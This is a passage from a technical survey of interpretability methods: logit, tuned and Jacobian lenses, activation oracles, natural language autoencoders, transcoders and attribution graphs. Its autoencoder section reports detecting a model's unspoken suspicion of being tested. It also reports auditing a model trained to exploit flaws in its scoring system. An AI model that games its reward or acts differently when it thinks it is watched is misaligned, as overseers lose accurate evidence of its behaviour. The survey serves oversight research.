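Lorsa and ACC++ leave the model under study unchanged. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead retrain the model so that its heads make far fewer connections between tokens. They give every head an on/off gate for each pair of tokens, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the prediction loss:

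$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[\text{open gates in layer } \ell\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

The training automatically adjusts the pressure towards sparsity so that the loss stays near the limit.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

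OLMo's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 5%. The model's performance on a range of benchmarks remained close to the original's.

The circuits were smaller in the sparse models. On a task that involved copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in GPT-2 small to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, but only nine in the sparse version. Across the tasks they tested in both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

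These circuits explain the retrained models but may not explain the originals, because the training encourages a sparse model to give the same outputs as the original without requiring it to compute them in the same way. The nine heads might be a simplified version of the 61 or a different solution to the same task, and we can't tell which from the size of a circuit. The method is therefore best suited to someone willing to use the sparse model in place of the original. Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, and they leave open how well the method works on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

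## Projecting internal states onto the vocabulary

An attention pattern shows which token positions a head copies from, but not what information is stored there. The logit lens, the simplest form of vocabulary projection, gives a quick look at that information. It comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2 by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, and applies the model's final steps to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

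$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

This takes one forward pass plus one matrix multiplication per state and requires no training. Apart from normalisation, the scores are the sum of the direct logit attributions of everything up to layer $\ell$.

In the made-up model with heads A and B and MLP M, the logit lens gives these readings at the last position of the clean prompt about Mary and John:

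| After | Residual stream | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head B | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| MLP M | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

After head B, the logit lens shows the two names tied, even though B's flag already determines the answer, because the flag is in the third entry, which the unembedding matrix ignores. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in an intermediate layer as in the last one. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but earlier layers can store information in directions that later layers still have to translate.

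A real prompt shows the same problem. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question whose answer is the colour of Mars but which doesn't name the planet. They compared the top-ranked word under the logit lens and two fitted alternatives, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens):

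| Depth in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38% to 58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

Reading "Mars" in the residual stream shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to get to "red", since it could be a by-product that no later component uses. To test this, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

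### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

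Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring this distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model stays frozen, so training needs only forward passes through it. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, the matrices still contain about 540 million numbers. Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did. Their interventions also suggested that the tuned lens relies on features similar to those the model uses.

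However, predicting the output is a different goal from reading the current state. In the Mars example, the tuned lens gives "red" before the J-lens shows any sign of "Mars". The tuned lens has learned to predict the answer from early clues, and these predictions displace the intermediate steps in its readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, $A_\ell$ was nearly the identity matrix, so almost all the improvement over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

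### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens measures what a small change in the state would do to the model's later states. Its matrix for layer $\ell$ is an average of derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell J_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Row $a$ and column $b$ of $J_\ell$ give the average change in entry $b$ of the final stream per unit change in entry $a$ at layer $\ell$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. To fit the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues

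1. run the model on a prompt of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer;
2. choose one entry of the final stream and run a backward pass from that entry at all positions, which gives its derivatives with respect to every earlier state;
3. repeat this for every other entry of the final stream;
4. average the results over token positions and over 1,000 prompts.

Suppose head A in the made-up model had softer attention, so that on average raising the flag by 1 added 0.3 to the final entry for "Mary" and subtracted 0.3 from the entry for "John". The third row of $J_\ell$ would then be (0.3, −0.3, 1), and the J-lens would read the state after head B as "Mary". With the original all-or-nothing attention, the derivative is zero, so the J-lens misses the flag, as attribution patching does.

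The average includes effects on later positions because a model often retrieves information before using it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

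The review also explains why derivatives might work better than a trained map. A regression learns what the model will probably represent at the end, given that it now represents basketball, and this includes associations that later layers add. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change with the rest of the prompt held fixed. In one idealised case the two approaches agree. If $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function of $x$ alone, Stein's lemma gives

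$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)\,g(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a linear regression. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of result to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout. But real activations are not normally distributed, and the final state also depends on other token positions, so the two lenses can differ a lot.

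Averaging over prompts makes the map reusable but less exact. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a nearly exact linear map for a single input, in models up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. This map has to be recomputed for each new input.

#### What fitting costs

Each prompt needs as many backward passes as the residual stream has entries. Since they compute gradients only for activations and not for weights, each takes about as much computation as a forward pass. On a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this gives the following rough estimates of GPU time:

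| Model | Width of residual stream | 1,000 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 4 days | 1 hour |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 7 weeks | 12 hours |

Ten prompts may be enough to fit a J-lens. In Sonnet 4.5, one fitted on ten prompts beat the logit lens and tuned lens, and more data brought only modest improvements. Fitting also takes less time with one pass for each of a few random combinations of entries, instead of one for each entry. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, uses 32 combinations per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, which reduces the number of passes by a factor of 128. Most users don't have to fit a lens, because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, provides J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

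#### Testing the words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a specific word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets covered two-step facts, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and passages that hint at a concept. They scored each lens by how high it ranked the missing word at its best layer. The tuned lens came last, and the J-lens came first on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step facts and the hinted concepts.

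They then tested whether the model used the directions that the lenses found. Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much on two-step questions as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. They also exchanged one word for another inside the residual stream. If $V$ has the J-lens directions for the two words as its rows and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = hV^{+}$ contains the state's coordinates along those directions, and the new state is

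$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)V$$

Swapping one country for another changed the answer to match in 42 of 48 cases. The same procedure failed in all 48 cases involving relations between numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap often produced the right answer, so a word can be readable even though its direction captures only part of what the model uses.

A word's absence is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. Sonnet 4.5 used the past tense when continuing a story, but "past" never appeared among the top J-lens words. It did appear when the same passage followed a question about when the events happened. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-lens finds mainly what a model can put into words or use flexibly, and that much routine processing happens elsewhere. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from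 tests on open models, finding that the method favours features that change slowly from token to token and strongly affect the output.

Another limitation is that each direction represents a single token, so in a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens gave only "black". Gurnee and colleagues' template lens covers about 12,700 whole words, using the average state just before each word would appear. It found "blackmail", but it takes a few hundred forward passes per word and sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

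The review reports a successful replication of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. It recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses but says to expect many false positives and missed concepts. Results may be worse on small models, where Neuronpedia found that swaps easily overshoot. One attempted replication on GPT-2 failed.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Blank and colleagues proposed the R-lens in 2026 on the theory that errors build up as the backward pass goes through many layers. It is fitted in the same way as the J-lens, but uses the rules behind relevance patching for the backward pass:

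- The normalisation factor $r$ counts as a constant.
- In the activation function $z\,\sigma(z)$, the factor $\sigma(z)$ counts as a constant, so the derivative is just $\sigma(z)$.
- Where a gated MLP multiplies two branches together, each branch receives half the credit.

The R-lens requires almost no more computation than the J-lens. The developers compared the two on five of the same kinds of task and counted how often the intermediate word was among the top ten. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens produced "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did so only in layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions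 in nearly all the models, though this test used only 30 questions.

So at least some early layers contain readable information that the J-lens misses. Researchers often avoid this problem by reading later layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reads each model at about two-thirds of its depth. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so readers can compare the two themselves.

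The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe in a short note, changes the averaging. Some token positions have very noisy derivatives, yet the J-lens gives all positions equal weight. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix $J_{\ell,k}$ to each cluster $k$, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_k w_{\ell,k}\, J_{\ell,k}$$

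In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words. Since the result is still one matrix per layer, using it takes no more computation than using the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate words more reliably than either predecessor, but they present the work as preliminary and give no figures.

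### Reading weights instead of states

All these lenses read a state that the model produced on some prompt. Projection also works on the weights themselves, so researchers can get an idea of what a head does without running the model. Two products of matrices describe a head in terms of tokens, with $W_E$ the embedding matrix:

$$C = W_E W_V W_O W_U, \qquad B = W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ of $C$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of token $t$, before normalisation, when it attends to token $s$. A head that copies tokens has large values on the diagonal of $C$. The same entry of $B$ measures how strongly a query from token $s$ matches a key from token $t$. In models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, this entry gives the match at distance zero, and the match changes as the tokens move apart.

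Early layers alter how a model represents each token, so raw embeddings often poorly approximate what later heads receive. Wang and colleagues instead used the residual stream after the first MLP to study the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. They multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. For the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

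This still takes little compute in very large models. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so $C$ would have 16 billion entries for each head. There is no need to compute it in full, because everything a head writes is a combination of the 128 rows of its $W_O$. Projecting these rows for all 16,128 heads takes about $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or about 20 seconds on the GPU assumed above, not counting the time to load the weights. Projecting the output vectors of all 6.7 million neurons takes just over a minute.

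The results show what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether it ever does. They also have the logit lens's weakness, because multiplying by $W_U$ ignores every layer in between. *DV-Lens* (2026) corrects for this by passing each weight vector $w$ through an averaged Jacobian $\bar J$ first:

$$\text{readout}(w) = w\,\bar J\,W_U$$

It does so for the query, key, value and output matrices and for the MLP weights. Estimating $\bar J$ requires prompts again. The readout describes an average response to a small change, which can differ from what the weights contribute on a particular prompt.

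### Describing a state in sentences

A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. A language model can write a fuller description if researchers insert the activation into its input. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' Patchscopes method does this without training, by placing an activation from one prompt into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. Karvonen and colleagues train models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" This training requires examples with known answers, such as activations from a conversation whose hidden instructions the researchers wrote.

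The question can influence an oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

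Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\big\lVert h - R(z)\big\rVert^2$$

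This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised large departures from the verbaliser's earlier style during the main training. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so there is little sign that they carry information in a hidden code.

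NLAs need far more computation than the lenses. The main training for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A 1,000-prompt J-lens takes roughly 26 GPU-hours by the estimate above. Each NLA description is about 500 tokens long, and describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. According to Neuronpedia, a small NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model handled simple concepts surprisingly well, but its developers could not reproduce more complex results such as planning in poetry.

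#### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Given a passage on Korean history, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more accurate than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this can't establish whether a particular claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check statements about the text against the text itself, but there is no comparable reference for the more interesting statements about what the model is planning or suspects.

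In one intervention, Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

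They also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. This rate isn't the probability that the model believes it is being tested, since it depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens.

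The most practical test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's strange behavior by chatting with it, without access to its training data. The result depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the network's midpoint revealed that the model had learned about the scoring flaws, but NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

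## Learned features and attribution graphs

Even a correct description of a model's internal state doesn't show how the model got there. To trace the steps, researchers need parts of the model that each do something they can describe. Whole MLPs are too large for this, since each one in Chinchilla has about 33,000 neurons, and attention heads are not much better. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that components of this size do many unrelated things across different texts.

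Single neurons are the obvious alternative to learned features, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored how well a person could interpret the neurons of a one-layer model. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron got 0 points out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

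### Superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. According to this explanation, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with slight overlap between the directions. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways neurons can become polysemantic. For example, the features might lie at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons.

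Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can space the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only feature 1 is active, the state is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products for both features are 0.5 when they should be 1. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so someone studying it alone would see a confusing mixture of them.

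Large models have much more room for features. Two random directions in a residual stream of width 4,096 typically have a dot product of about 1/64. With 100 features active at strength 1, the overlaps add a tolerable error of about 0.16 to each reading, but with 10,000 active the error grows to about 1.6, which is larger than the signal itself.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model uses superposition, one can try to recover the features by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

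$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = a\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the entries of $a$ are the features' activations, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while most entries of $a$ are zero. (Researchers keep the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. Otherwise the training could evade the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the rows.) *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study of a one-layer model in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features.

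The reconstruction loses information, sometimes more than it appears to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time replaces the residual stream at a single layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

An SAE also describes only activations, not the computation between them. If SAEs find a "Texas" feature before an MLP and an "Austin" feature after it, they don't show what the MLP did in between. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP's computation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

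Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x_\ell\, W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a_{\ell'}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The loss adds the squared errors over all layers to a sparsity penalty:

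$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat m_\ell - m_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_{\ell,i}\big)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so making an already strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. Training therefore mostly reduces the number of active features rather than their strength.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) write to multiple layers because models often amplify one idea repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

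### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one particular next token on one particular prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues

1. replace every MLP with the CLT features that are active on the prompt;
2. freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run;
3. add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction;
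4. compute how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output;
5. prune everything that contributes little to the output;
6. change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the substitute's output exactly matches the model's. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it for any dictionary, even a random one.

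Freezing makes the fourth step simple. The MLPs were the main remaining nonlinearity and the features bridge over them, so everything between two features is now linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\; J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

where $J_{\ell \to t}$ is the derivative of the stream that $t$ reads with respect to the stream that $s$ writes to at layer $\ell$, with all the frozen parts held constant. If $s$ has an activation of 2, and each unit of it raises $t$'s input by 0.4 directly and by 0.1 through an attention head, the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold (apart from any constant bias), so nothing is missing from the sum except what the error terms hide.

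#### Paths, errors and pruning

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which ones matter, the researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from a feature G and 25% from an error term, and G gets 75% of its input from an input token and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the token, which here is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, giving more weight to more influential nodes, and here it is 75%.

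Errors therefore compound along a path, which explains much of the CLT's advantage. For one prompt, the CLT and separate transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On the Copenhagen example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 without it. Since $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, path length alone could account for the gap, though the figures come from different prompts.

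Pruning loses some of the explanation in return for a graph that a person can read. For one acronym prompt, the trade-off looked like this:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". They tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

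### What the graphs found

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on 18L, a small 18-layer model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt contains features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these combine into a "say DAG" feature. Suppressing the features for one word weakened the matching letter features, as expected from the graph.

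The clearest case is addition. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The last-digit path goes through "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Such an intermediate step has to exist, because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing $f(x, y)$ for the input to a feature on the problem $x + y$,

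$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

At least when the threshold is zero, a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect a sum of 5 in a single step.

When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, because adding 9 to itself could explain the 8 in 98, but adding 6 to itself would have given 92 in the second case.

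#### How close the substitute is

Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest CLT matched 18L's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones.

| Model | Features | Average features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

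Haiku's error was nearly twice as large, even with three times as many features. Adding features helped in both models, but with diminishing returns for the graphs.

A substitute model can match the original model's outputs while using different mechanisms. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model does this, the CLT's shorter graph omits it. A more direct test is to change a feature and compare the effects in the substitute and the model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers, and the substitute's effects became badly wrong in size. Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse on this test. The graphs were better at ranking effects, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on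 another and the measured effect of removing the first.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Haiku, reports that the graphs gave the Anthropic team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from these successes, so they don't represent what a user should expect from a new prompt.

Readable features can also mislead researchers. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish.) They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

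### From one prompt to many

A graph covers a single prompt. To describe a circuit in general, one can multiply a source feature's decoder vectors by a target feature's encoder vector, which gives a weight that doesn't depend on the prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

Unfortunately, millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly all of them have some weight between them. Many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active on the same text:

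$$V_{st}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

After the correction, most of the top connections of a "say a game name" feature made sense. But the correction can push connections with tiny weights to the top, so the ranking partly reflects which features occur together rather than which ones the model connects. The unweighted version worked well for addition, where the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit problems.

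CircuitLasso replaces interventions with sparse regression. The lasso, the standard method for this, predicts one variable from many others and penalises the size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Each variable that remains has a candidate edge to the predicted one. Regression can reuse activations from ordinary runs, whereas interventions require new runs. But if two earlier features are almost always active together, the lasso may keep the one that the model doesn't use. Interventions can distinguish them by changing one feature at a time.

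### What it costs

The original model has to run only once per prompt, but the dictionary has to be trained first. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training such dictionaries. They trained 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, about a million in total, on 300 million tokens of web text. This took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours.

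The stored activations took up about 20 terabytes. Storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the files reduced this to about 4 terabytes but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. Elsewhere, the paper reports a maximum compression of 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 terabytes. The resulting CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explained 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95.

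Costs rise steeply with model size because a CLT needs a separate decoder for each pair of layers. For $L$ layers, a stream of width $d$ and $N$ features per layer, the number of parameters is

$$\underbrace{L\,N\,d}_{\text{encoders}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}L(L+1)\,N\,d}_{\text{decoders}}$$

If $N$ stays at 32 times $d$, as in the Llama 3.2 1B experiment, this gives:

| Model | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoder for each layer |
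|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 billion | 4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 300 billion | 34 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

A 70-trillion-parameter CLT would be impractical to train. A practical CLT for the same size of model would need far fewer features per layer, or features that write to only a few later layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that the improvement in their graphs justified the cost of training CLTs, but that per-layer transcoders and even plain neurons can also give useful results.

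Other researchers can avoid this work by using published dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data, over 5,000 times as much as the uncompressed Llama activations.

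Building the graphs also takes compute. One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges, but each feature needs a separate pass. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 23,500.

### The gap left by frozen attention

An attribution graph shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. In the made-up model with heads A and B and MLP M, head B's flag affects the answer only by changing where head A attends. If the graph treats attention weights as constants, the flag has no edge to the output, even though swapping it reverses the answer.

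The same thing probably happens in real graphs. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts through attention patterns. Their interventions can't show whether it does, because they also hold the attention weights fixed. Successful interventions are therefore not evidence about how the model determines where to attend.

One can fill the gap by breaking down the attention score itself, as ACC++ does, but into one term for each pair of features active at the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues used this method to find the "correct answer" feature in Haiku. With 1,000 active features at each token, however, a single score has a million terms, and each head computes a score for every pair of tokens in the prompt.

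A complete replacement model also replaces the attention blocks with simpler Lorsa heads, each of which reads and writes a single direction. Every step in the resulting graph belongs to either a transcoder feature or a Lorsa head, and the pairwise breakdown explains where each Lorsa head attends. Researchers have built one for Qwen3 1.7B. The Lorsa heads add their own reconstruction error to that of the transcoders, and their queries and keys are still the hardest part to interpret. Draye and colleagues instead plan for CLT-Forge to use models retrained to have sparse attention, so that there are fewer connections to explain.

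### The case for going back to neurons

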